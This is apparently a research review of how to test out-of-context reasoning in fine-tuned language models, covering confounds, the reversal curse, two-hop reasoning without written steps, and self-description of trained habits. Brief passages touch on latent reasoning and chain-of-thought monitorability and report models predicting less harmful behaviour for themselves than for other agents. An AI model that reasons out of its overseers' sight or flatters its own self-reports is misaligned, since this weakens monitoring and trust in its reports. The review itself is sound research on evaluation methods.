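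They measured where the model ranked the right answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top place. With true pairs, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13 for all five models. With swapped pairs, it ranged from 0.19 for Gemma to 4.55 for Qwen. Ranking all ten candidates at random would give 4.5, and ranking the languages first, in random order, would give about 2. Gemma clearly learned the swapped pairs, but Qwen did no better than chance, and Mistral, at 2.10, did about as well as picking a language at random. For those two models, nearly all the success on the true pairs depended on what they had learned about the cities in pretraining.

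Huang and colleagues also taught the models arbitrary links, such as between a person's country and the programming language they use. The models often extended these links to new people, which the researchers call hallucination. But if everyone in the training data from a certain country codes in Java, it isn't unreasonable to guess that a new person from there does too. The guess may be false, but it comes from the training data.

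An easier check is to measure directly how much a model favors a name. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then reversed the original test by putting sample replies in the prompt and asking the model for its own name. They also asked without any samples, to see how often it would give each name anyway.

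GPT-4o was more likely to call itself Pangolin when given sample replies in German than when given no samples. But samples full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl, so they can't explain any correct "Axolotl" answers. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably infer any of the names. Models without the descriptions never identified themselves as the chatbots, which is expected because they had no way of knowing the names.

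### Random names, or none

Using random strings as names avoids most of the problem. *Connecting the Dots* named its functions with strings of six random lowercase letters, and kept only strings that the model reads as three tokens, or chunks of text, so that no name would be easier to process than another. It used new strings for each of the ten fine-tuned models. This has much the same effect as swapping names, because if one model's string happens to suggest the right function, the next model's string probably won't. Some random names still aren't neutral, as the trouble with names beginning "py" shows.

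Another experiment in the same paper, Mixture of Functions, uses no names. The researchers picked two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, from a list of five and trained a model on examples of both. Each document showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two functions, without indicating which function it was or how many functions there were. They trained 20 GPT-3.5 models this way, two for each possible pair.

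The models then had to pick, from a list of all five functions, the ones that could have been in use. An answer counted as correct only if it included both of the right functions and no others, so a model picking two at random would be right one time in ten. The GPT-3.5 models beat their baseline, which was how often models chose that pair in general, but their scores were still low. They also beat the baselines when asked how many functions there were or what the largest possible output was for a given input.

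This rules out names as the source of the answer, although the prompt's format partly replaced them as a cue. The researchers got better results when they began the test with a prompt in the style of the training data, with the outputs blanked out. They acknowledge that the model still had to connect what it had learned to a particular prompt format. The format was the same for every pair of functions, so it couldn't reveal the answer, but it indicated which part of the training the question was about.

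Mixture of Functions is also harder because the model has to keep two functions apart and name both. We therefore can't tell from the low scores how much of the success in the named experiments depended on having a name.

### Keywords and looser associations

Fine-tuning can also create new word associations. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models one odd text at a time and looked for side effects. One text, about hurricanes, ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model was more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as "vermilion".

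They repeated this with 1,320 texts and found the effect in three families of models. It was strongest when the model gave the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and much weaker in prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries. So a model that has just been trained on many texts about a German-speaking chatbot might mention German whenever the topic is languages, without having learned which chatbot speaks it.

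In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) designed an experiment to separate this kind of word matching from understanding. They trained models on short profiles of teachers, in which 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women. They also added general statements about countries without profiles, such as that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The models then wrote profiles of Italian teachers.

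Several features of the design guard against simpler explanations. The matched control was a model trained on the profiles alone. For every choice of countries, the researchers also trained models with the statements reversed, so that Italy's teachers were mostly men, and with the European and African patterns exchanged. Anything the model had learned about Italian teachers in pretraining would then favor the wrong answer as often as the right one. About half the statements used negatives, such as "almost no teachers are men", so the words for men and women appeared about equally often.

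The researchers then removed more of the words that the statements and the test had in common. They measured the effect as a change in the log-odds of the gender in the statements:

| Version | Largest GPT-3 | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Test names the capital city, not the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name cities, test names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
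| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile starts with the teacher's name, not gender | not run | 0.87 |

If the probability of a woman starts at 20%, an effect of 0.52 raises it to about 30%, and an effect of 0.22 raises it to about 24%. A model that fully accepted the statements would have given a probability of around 90%. The effects are small, but they remained after every change, which simple matching of identical words can't explain.

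It is less clear that the results required reasoning. "Rome" and "Italy" are closely related in any language model, as are "women" and "female", so an association between meanings, rather than exact words, could produce all of these results. The use of negatives is the best evidence against this, because a model that ignored the word "no" would get half the statements backwards.

The other experiments in the paper had mixed results. In a model trained to refuse medical advice, statements in favour of giving it about a particular body part raised the chance of such advice from about 1% to 3%. But in a test with weather reports, where even years were sunny and odd years rainy or the other way round, statements about particular years had no measurable effect.

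A looser association might affect a model's answers even when the training data contains no relevant statements. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* tested this by training one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the American South. If cultural associations carry over by themselves, the first model should have become more liberal and the second more conservative.

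Both models' answers to nine political questions moved well away from the original model's, but they mostly moved together and in no consistent partisan direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights, and both sometimes gave abortion the highest possible rating. A researcher who had trained only the Southern model might have concluded from its support for gun rights that it had picked up Southern politics. That explanation is probably wrong, because the coastal model also became more supportive of gun rights.

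The models may just have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. They also became less coherent, sometimes contradicting a rating or writing nonsense when asked to explain it. The result comes from one base model with fewer than 100 training examples per version, so it is only modest evidence that cultural associations don't carry over. It is better evidence that a difference from the original model's answers doesn't show what caused the difference.

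### Hints in rewordings, answer options and instructions

Another risk of generating hundreds of rewordings automatically is that ChatGPT might illustrate the description of Pangolin with a sample reply in German, and the model could then copy that reply instead of inferring the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand for such examples, as did Imran and colleagues. Checking would not help for Quokka, because its description has to include the reply.

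A model could also begin its reply with "Pangolin answers in German", which would put the reasoning in context. Berglund and colleagues checked ten replies per task for each prompt that wasn't meant to encourage this and found no cases.

Multiple-choice questions always give something away, because the right answer is among the options. *Connecting the Dots* chose the wrong options carefully and asked each question about the hidden cities with the five options in all 120 orders, so a model couldn't gain by preferring the letter A. In the questions about functions, the wrong options were always other functions from the same experiment, so a model couldn't find the right one just by recognising which function had appeared in training.

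The same paper used identical standing instructions in training and testing, and these don't single out an answer either. In the function experiment, they described the model as a "superintelligent python interpreter". But repeating the instructions makes the test look more like the training data, and a model that could use its knowledge only under those instructions would score just as well as one that could use it anywhere. *Story Imprinting* changed the setting more. The researchers trained the model to write whole stories on request, then tested it in multi-turn conversations unrelated to stories.

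## Does the learned fact survive a change of question format?

In the Functions task of *Connecting the Dots*, each training document was a short Python program that gave one input and one output of a function. A model trained on an example where x + 14 turns 19 into 33 could give the right output for 20 without having learned that the function adds 14. It may have memorised the output for 20 too, or picked up a rough pattern in the digits.

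These shortcuts are much less useful in a held-out format, a form of question that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Training never rewarded the model for writing "x + 14", so a correct definition can't be a copy of a training answer. How far a test moves away from the training data matters too. For x + 14, it could use:

- **New data:** "What is the output for 150?", when the training inputs stopped at 98. The model has to do the same kind of calculation on a new number.
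- **A new question type:** "Which input gives 90?" The answer is still a number, but the calculation is different.
- **A new level of abstraction:** "What does this function compute?" The answer is the rule itself.

As the question format moves further from the one used in training, pattern matching becomes a less plausible explanation for correct answers, but the model also needs more skills that fine-tuning didn't teach. For example, it may be able to apply a rule without being able to describe it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) notes that people can also learn rules they can't articulate, and that sorting examples correctly doesn't show which rule a model has learned, or whether it has learned one at all.

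### The same functions, asked about in different ways

*Connecting the Dots* tested the functions in several formats. For the definition, the model had to write Python code, which the researchers ran on a range of inputs, so any correct expression counted. For the description, it chose among five descriptions in English. The inverse question gave an output and asked for a possible input, and composition applied one function to the output of another. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer with these average probabilities:

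| Question | Score | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in code | 43% | 3% | 40 points |
| Description in English | 74% | 20% | 54 points |
| Inverse | 60% | 11% | 49 points |
| Composition | 23% | 8% | 15 points |

The definitions are the most convincing result, because the model had to produce the rule without options to choose from. Some other questions required much less knowledge. One asked only for the function's class, such as addition or integer division, so a model that wrongly defined x + 5 as x + 2 could still have answered it correctly.

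The composition result is weak, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper's text reports a gain over the baseline of 6% for composition and 20% for adding or subtracting two functions' outputs. The table shows a 15-point difference for composition, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The two numbers may cover different sets of functions.

Composition and addition were not really held-out formats either. The researchers trained eight of the 19 functions on combined prompts, which composed functions, added or subtracted their outputs, or added whole numbers to them. They then tested combinations of functions that the model had seen only individually. A good score therefore shows that the model could use a newly learned function in a familiar kind of combination, not that it could work out how to combine functions without being trained to.

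The researchers included the combined prompts in training because composition was otherwise too hard for the model. Failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a fact. The models could usually define x − 1, though they had never seen it in a combined prompt. Someone who tested only composition, without the extra training, might have concluded that the models had learned nothing about x − 1.

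### Inverses and the reversal curse

Some inverse questions are easier than they look, because any input that produces the stated output counts as correct. For x mod 2, x mod 3, max(x, −2) and the identity function, the model can just repeat the number in the question. A model that ignored the request for an inverse and applied every function forwards would get those four right, and also −x, which is its own inverse. That is five of the 19 functions, or about 26% if the questions covered them equally. The models scored 60%, and they could also invert x + 883, where neither repeating the number nor applying the function forwards works.

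This success seems to conflict with the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts in each order, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model failed similarly if given the description. It assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one, so its probabilities showed no sign of the fact either. Models could answer in the reverse order when the original fact was in the prompt.

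*Connecting the Dots* suggests two reasons why its models avoided the reversal curse. The functions were simple, unlike arbitrary links between invented people and descriptions, and the models had already learned in pretraining how to invert a function. This is plausible because the question contains the function's name. The model can go from the name to "adds 14", the direction it was trained in, and then subtract 14, without having to recall an input from an output.

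Later work mostly supports this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study of how models learn relations, attributes the reversal curse to the order in which models read and produce text, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on structured relational data can infer reverse facts they have never seen. The curse therefore depends on how a model stores knowledge, and learning the structure of a relation can help the model infer the reverse fact.

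In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what training must include for a model to recall a fact in reverse. Ordinary next-word training left accuracy near zero. Models did better when training sometimes hid the first item in a fact and made them fill it in, and BERT-Large reached 86.4% on invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid that item, accuracy fell to 0%.

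This matters for the inverse questions because *Connecting the Dots* trained its models only on their replies, so they never had to predict an input. If they had memorised a table of inputs and outputs, they would probably have done poorly at inferring inputs from outputs, so their success suggests they had learned a rule. The comparison is indirect, since Coda-Forno and colleagues used smaller models and different material.

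A closer parallel to the reversal curse would be to ask for the name of the function that adds 5. *Connecting the Dots* did ask this, and the models could answer, but the question listed five names as options. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that listing options can change the result completely. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented people and asked it to match descriptions with names:

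| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Random guessing among four options would give 25%. A researcher using only open questions would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't connect the description to the name after name-first training. Someone using only multiple choice would wrongly conclude that it had learned almost nothing from description-first training.

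Lin and colleagues argue that models tend to start from a name when they recall a fact. When the options include names, a model can recall what it knows about each person and pick the one who fits. A simple association between name and description doesn't explain the results well, because the two appeared together in both kinds of training. The GPT-3.5 models could have used the same method on the function names, recalling what each function computes, so their success doesn't show that they had overcome the reversal curse.

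### Do the definitions match the model's own outputs?

If a single learned representation drives all of a model's answers, its mistakes should be consistent. For example, a model that wrongly defines a function as 2x should also give outputs close to 2x when asked to evaluate it. After *Connecting the Dots* came out, a reader asked whether this was true, and one of the researchers ran a quick check.

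For each fine-tuned model and function, the researcher compared accuracy on inputs outside the training range with accuracy at stating the definition. The correlation was only about 0.16, so a linear relationship would explain less than 3% of the variation. The researcher had expected the two accuracies to rise together.

The second check used the function 1.75x and one model. The model was right on 82% of inputs outside the training range, but its definitions of the function were much worse, and included 2x, 2.8x, 3.5x, 15.72x and several of Python's internal labels for a function. Its outputs matched the true function much better than they matched its own definitions.

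This is strong evidence, at least for this model and function, that the model does not use one stored definition for every answer. If it had calculated its outputs from 3.5x, an input of 10 would have given 35, not 17.5. But both kinds of answer could still depend on the same representation, with different errors arising as each is produced. The researcher thought the wrong outputs generally looked more like noise or calculation errors than the result of a wrong multiplier.

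The low correlation is harder to interpret. If most models gave nearly perfect outputs for most functions, output accuracy would vary little, which could hide a link with the definitions. Functions also differ in how hard they are to calculate and how hard they are to describe. A better test would train many models on one function and check whether those that define it as 2x also give outputs nearer to 2x.

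*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) measured the correlation between the ability to state the rules of text games and the ability to play them efficiently. It was 0.54 across models and tasks, and 0.85 for humans. The comparison is loose because these models had the relevant experience in the prompt and needed no fine-tuning. Stronger models may also be better at both playing and explaining, which would raise the correlation even if the two abilities were largely unrelated.

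Coins allow a more direct check, because a model's own simulated flips reveal the bias it has learned. In the coin task of *Connecting the Dots*, the models learned exaggerated biases. When a coin landed heads 80% of the time in training, they gave heads a probability of over 90%. To test whether the models were stating these learned biases instead of the true ones, the researchers rescored the answers against the learned biases. GPT-4's score for stating a coin's bias rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so the result was inconclusive.

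Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model to simulate 100 coins. They also trained it to state the bias of half of them. For the other 50 it saw only flips, and the researchers set aside ten of these for a final test. On the other 40, the stated biases had an R² of −0.23, where 1 means they match the flips perfectly and a negative value means they do worse than always stating the average. The model had learned to answer this type of question and could simulate the coins, but its answers didn't match its own flips.

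The researchers then rewarded the model for stating biases that predicted its flips on those 40 coins, and its score rose to 0.65. On the ten coins set aside, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, although the model had never been trained to state their biases. It must have learned something about those biases from the flips, and the extra training made it better at reporting them. Its low score before that training therefore understated what it had learned.

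A model may score well in two formats without using the same representation for both. When Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that could answer in both directions, the forward and reverse versions of a fact seemed to be stored separately, though their tests could have missed a nonlinear connection. But Wang and colleagues got Gemma 3 to answer questions about the function 3x + 2 by adding a single trained vector wherever the function's name appeared. So one change can support several kinds of answer, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether fine-tuning produced such a change.

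### Changing the wording

Even within one format, the wording can affect the score. *Connecting the Dots* reports that its results are sensitive to prompts, especially for Mixture of Functions. The researchers wrote most of their training data as Python code because this had worked better in early trials. For the coins, they tried many ways of asking for the bias, including a direct question about the probability of heads. They chose to have the model write a Python class for the coin because this worked slightly better than the others.

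Choosing the best wording makes a model look more capable than it would with a typical question. Comparing it with a baseline that uses the same wording helps, but if researchers try enough versions, one may beat its baseline by luck. Choosing several wordings in advance and reporting the average would be safer. In a reversal test on real celebrities, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They similarly warn that slightly different prompts might raise the accuracy, even though they had already allowed ten attempts at each question and counted one correct answer as a success.

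A model's probabilities can also show learning that its preferred answer doesn't. In *Connecting the Dots*, all the models favoured 0.8 when asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, so their preferred answers didn't distinguish the two coins. But models trained on a 0.8 coin favoured 0.8 more strongly, so the training data had affected their probabilities. GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating the exact bias, but it did very well when asked to bet on the coin, which required knowing only which side was more likely to come up.

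## When two facts must be combined, can a shortcut supply the answer?

Answering a two-hop question requires combining two separate facts. In Evans's Nobel example, the facts are that Taylor Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the literature prize that year. The year is the bridge between them and doesn't appear in the question.

A model can sometimes give the right answer without finding the bridge. A similar question is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could reach that answer without knowing her birth year. Johansson is American, so text about her often mentions the United States, and that association may be enough. The United States has also hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, which makes it a good guess for any question about Olympic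 hosts. Or the model may have memorised the question and its answer from a web page.

The Swift question is less vulnerable to the first two shortcuts, because few documents are likely to mention both Swift and Cela, and there are more than a hundred literature laureates to choose from. Memorisation is a growing problem, though, because Evans's page includes both the question and the answer, so a model trained on a copy of that page could repeat the answer.

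### Removing shortcuts from real questions

Researchers can detect some shortcuts by deleting part of the question. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models on questions such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They also asked versions without the band's name or without the first relation, the record label. If a model could still name the right founder, it didn't need both facts, so they excluded the question. The Olympics question would probably fail this check, because "the United States" is a likely answer even without Johansson's name.

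The check can't detect a memorised question, since the model may need the full wording to recall the answer. It can also miss an association that is too weak to produce the answer on its own but strong enough to help when the model sees the full question.

A stricter method is to search the pretraining text for documents that mention both ends of the chain, such as Johansson and the United States, and drop any question that has one. With a closed model, researchers can search only public collections of web text, which may not match what the model was trained on. The filter also removes some questions that the model would have answered by real inference, because a shared document doesn't prove that the model used it. The remaining questions tend to involve less famous pairs, which may be harder for other reasons. Filtering can therefore replace an overestimate of the model's ability to join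 facts with an underestimate.

Balesni and colleagues counted only questions where the model had answered both single-fact questions correctly, so ignorance of the facts couldn't explain a failure. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nine leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. When the models could write out the steps, they got at least some questions right in most categories.

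The researchers suggested that the successes came from categories in which the two facts had appeared together in pretraining. This is plausible, but they didn't search for documents containing both facts. Some kinds of fact may also have been easier for the models to recall than others, which would produce the same uneven pattern without any shortcut.

### Invented facts in separate documents

Invented facts avoid the problem of unknown pretraining data. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge between the two facts.

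They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts from every chain. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts were always in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models the task. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

The models learned the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. This control shows that both facts were in the weights and that the models could interpret the questions. Without written steps, accuracy was no better than chance, and for Llama it was zero.

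Zero accuracy could still hide some learning, so the researchers also looked at the loss, which is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. They compared it with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions:

advantage = average of −ln P(another question's answer) − average of −ln P(right answer)

If the model gave each of 243 possible cities the same probability, both averages would be ln 243, or about 5.5, and the advantage would be zero. If it always gave the right city a probability of 2% and some other city a higher one, its accuracy would be zero, but its loss on the right answers would fall to 3.9. The comparison works much like the shuffled-prompt baseline, because a general bias toward some cities affects both averages.

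Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models whose loss the researchers could calculate, had almost no advantage at any point in training. They showed no sign of connecting the right city to the question, even as a lower-ranked answer.

The order in which a model recalls facts may explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. A model's layers run in sequence, so if the fact about Russ's marriage is stored in a later layer than the fact about Hay's birthplace, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than zero.

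To test this, the researchers trained the first fact into Llama's early layers and the second into later ones. The loss improved slightly but stayed close to chance. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge in its activations. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

### What happens when the facts appear together

The researchers then put both facts in each chain in the same document, with the marriage before the birthplace. Llama's accuracy without written reasoning rose above chance. The researchers presented this as evidence that models can join facts under the right conditions, but their explanation describes a shortcut. If Russ and Showing appear in the same document, training can link them directly, and the model can answer without using Hay. A search for shared documents would have removed these questions.

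To make the link less direct, they put other material between the two facts. Remarks about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference, but facts about other invented families lowered accuracy. With ten other families in between, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss remained better than the shuffled baseline, so the model had learned something that accuracy didn't measure. It may still have been an association, because Russ and Showing still appeared in the same document.

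They also tested Llama without fine-tuning, putting the facts in its prompt along with facts about ten other families. Accuracy was again above zero. But picking one of the 11 birthplaces at random would be right 9% of the time, so only a score well above that would be evidence of reasoning. And because the facts were in the prompt, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can combine facts from its training.

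### How the claim changed

The title of the paper's first version stated that models trained on "A→B" and "B→C" fail to learn "A→C", and the abstract concluded that they lack a general ability to join facts without writing out the steps. The researchers compared this failure to the reversal curse and suggested that it might be a fundamental limitation.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* is a later version of the same paper, revised and renamed. Its most important new experiment joined an invented fact to a real one. For example, the model might learn in fine-tuning that an invented person is linked to a real chemical element, and then have to say when that element was discovered. It had to know the date from pretraining.

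| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps | Loss compared with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, separate documents | Chance | About the same |
| Both invented, same document | Above chance | Better |
| Both invented, same document, ten other families in between | Chance | Better |
| One invented, one real | About 20% on average | Better |

The last row is the best evidence in the paper that a model can join two facts. No pretraining document could have linked an invented person to a discovery date, and the fine-tuning data didn't include that date. Guessing popular answers might produce some correct ones, but it wouldn't make the right answers more probable than shuffled ones. The results varied widely with the type of bridge and answer, so an average of 20% doesn't mean the model could answer one in five questions of every kind.

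After this result, the experiment still showed that the models failed to join two invented facts from separate documents, but it no longer supported the original claim that they couldn't join facts in general.

The revised paper warns that real facts can produce false successes, because the model may have seen the answer alongside the question's subject, and that invented facts can produce false failures, because fine-tuning on them is so unlike pretraining. For example, the invented person Hay appeared in only two facts, once as Russ's spouse and once as someone with a birthplace. A real person or place usually appears in many facts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, which may help a model recognise it in both roles.

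Balesni and colleagues suggested something similar in the first version of their paper. They hypothesized that a model learns one representation of Hay for naming Russ's spouse and a different one for looking up Hay's birthplace, so it fails when it must use the first representation to look up the birthplace. Writing "Hay" solves the problem because the model can then read the name as new input. If pretraining gives real bridges a representation that works in both roles, this would explain the contrast between invented and real facts, but they didn't show that pretraining does this.

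The distinction also helps explain earlier experiments. Models scored at most 9% on the alias test for Pangolin, which required them to combine two invented facts. They did much better on the food questions about hidden cities, which required them to combine something learned in fine-tuning with knowledge from pretraining. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the results fit the same pattern. A researcher who tests a newly learned fact with a question that also requires another new fact may wrongly conclude that the model never learned the first one.

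### Newer models and facts from pretraining

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found much better performance in newer models tested on real facts. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, he wrote questions that use a number as the bridge. One asks who was Miss America in the year you get by adding 1900 to Tupac Shakur's age at death. A document is unlikely to mention both Shakur and a 1920s beauty queen.

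Greenblatt chose unrelated facts so that shortcuts would be unlikely, but he didn't search training data for documents containing both. He gave each type of question enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. He applied the same rule to the bridges, so a model couldn't do well by guessing a common intermediate number. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, turning two hops into one.

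The scores below show how much it helped to add filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gives the model more computation before it has to answer:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Guessing could achieve its three-hop score, and the Opus score of 7% is only slightly better. Gemini's scores are much too high to be explained by guessing. With four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

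Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and marked the response wrong if any reasoning came back. The model might still have occasionally reasoned without the service returning the text, but he put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Its near-chance score on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since a model that was writing out the steps should have answered many of those correctly too.

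Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of those with four hops. This task was easier because the model could match the exact words in one table to those in the next. Opus 4 also did better on a set of questions about better-known facts, where its two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

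A model's result on one famous question can be misleading. In January 2023, Leo Gao posted a forecasting question about whether models would be able to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, but scored 36% on a new set of similar questions. Greenblatt thinks the cube makes Gao's question unusually easy and that the model may have been a bit lucky. The model may also have memorised the answer, since the puzzle had been online for almost three years. The new questions are the better measure either way, and Greenblatt removed them from his public code to keep them useful.

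### Longer chains without written steps

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. He made up many of the questions so that the models couldn't have memorised them, and left the answers out of the copy of his post on the forum LessWrong to keep future models from learning them. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for either model.

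Four of the questions have the same answer but begin at different distances from it. The shortest asks about the inventor whose name is on Belgrade's international airport, and wants the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The others describe Belgrade less and less directly:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
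| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This sequence works as a control for lucky guesses, even though Subramani didn't present it as one. If Astra just had a favourite element, its score would be about the same on all four questions. The same goes for a shortcut at the end of the chain. Few international airports carry an inventor's name, so a model might guess the inventor without working out the city. But a model that relied on that guess should have done equally well however the question described Belgrade. Astra's accuracy instead fell as the chain grew longer, which suggests that it was using at least some of the earlier steps. (The gap between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 runs of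 each.)

Subramani concedes that Astra may have skipped steps in some questions. He estimates its limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. This rough estimate comes from a small set of handwritten questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

Broader tests also show a large jump, though they don't isolate the ability to join facts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, they put this at about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. They kept their datasets private to avoid contaminating future training data, but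 they acknowledge that some questions test recall, so these estimates don't measure reasoning alone.

A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 of these benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard questions to estimate its time horizon precisely. The likely range is 15 to 40 minutes. Tasks that chain several look-ups were among those where Astra clearly improved.

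It isn't settled why Astra is so much better. Subramani suspects the reason is its looped architecture, which passes text through some of the same layers more than once. A model that finds the bridge too late on the first pass could then look up the second fact on the next. He doubts OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent, because a more intelligent model would still need some mechanism for retrieving one fact after another. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that both factors can matter. Reasoning without written steps improved with some changes in architecture, and also when the base model became better at predicting text.

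These newer results all concern facts the models learned in pretraining, so they don't show whether Astra could connect Russ to Showing after learning the two facts in separate fine-tuning documents. Looping would help if the order of the layers were the main obstacle. But in Llama, putting the facts in the right order wasn't enough. If the problem is that a model can't use its new representation of Hay to look anything up, a second pass through the same layers might not help either.

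## Does a fine-tuned model's account of its behaviour come from what it learned?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a habit as well as a fact, and researchers can then ask the model to describe the habit. Betley and colleagues trained models to always choose a risky option over a safe one, but, as Wang and colleagues explain, the training data didn't label which option was risky. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a trained model later answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries.

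Three cheaper explanations need ruling out:

- Training may have made risk-related words more likely everywhere. The model would then call itself risky, but it might call a cautious accountant risky too.
- The model may give a stock answer that it would give about any AI system, or would have given about itself before training.
- The question may invite the answer.

### Does the question invite the answer?

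Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the open model Gemma 2 9B and counted 100% of its answers as self-aware. In one question, they asked whether the model preferred risk or safety, which it could have answered correctly half the time by guessing. In another, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. This hints that its behaviour is unusual, and for an AI assistant the unusual answer is probably "risky".

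Their main results don't include the original model's score on these questions, so we can't tell how much of the 100% came from the wording. In a side experiment, the researchers steered a Qwen model with what training on risky choices had added, and it gave self-aware answers to the risk questions at least 92% of the time. When they steered it with what training on insecure code had added, it did so only 10% or 11% of the time, so the wording alone didn't produce the answer, at least in that model.

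Betley and colleagues had a better control, because they trained some models to seek risk and others to avoid it. A leading question or a stock answer would push the answers of both kinds in the same direction. Plunkett and colleagues report that both kinds described themselves with significant accuracy.

Naming the trait still seems to make the task much easier. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a wide range of habits, such as always buying the cheapest home, then asked general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Models of 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described the habit less than 10% of the time, so a score on a question like "risk or safety?" is a poor guide to what a model would volunteer. The models may still have had something to report, because after the researchers trained an extra adapter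 on examples of correct reports, the 14-billion-parameter models described 77% of habits that the adapter had not seen.

### Would the model say the same of anyone?

*Strangers to Themselves* showed models the exact items from nine behavioural tests and asked them to predict either their own results or those of "capable AI agents in general". The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about agents in general. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

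These results show that a generic answer can be mistaken for self-knowledge. They concern behaviour the models already had, so they don't show that a model trained on gambles gives a generic answer. A useful test would be to ask the risk-trained models how AI assistants in general approach risk.

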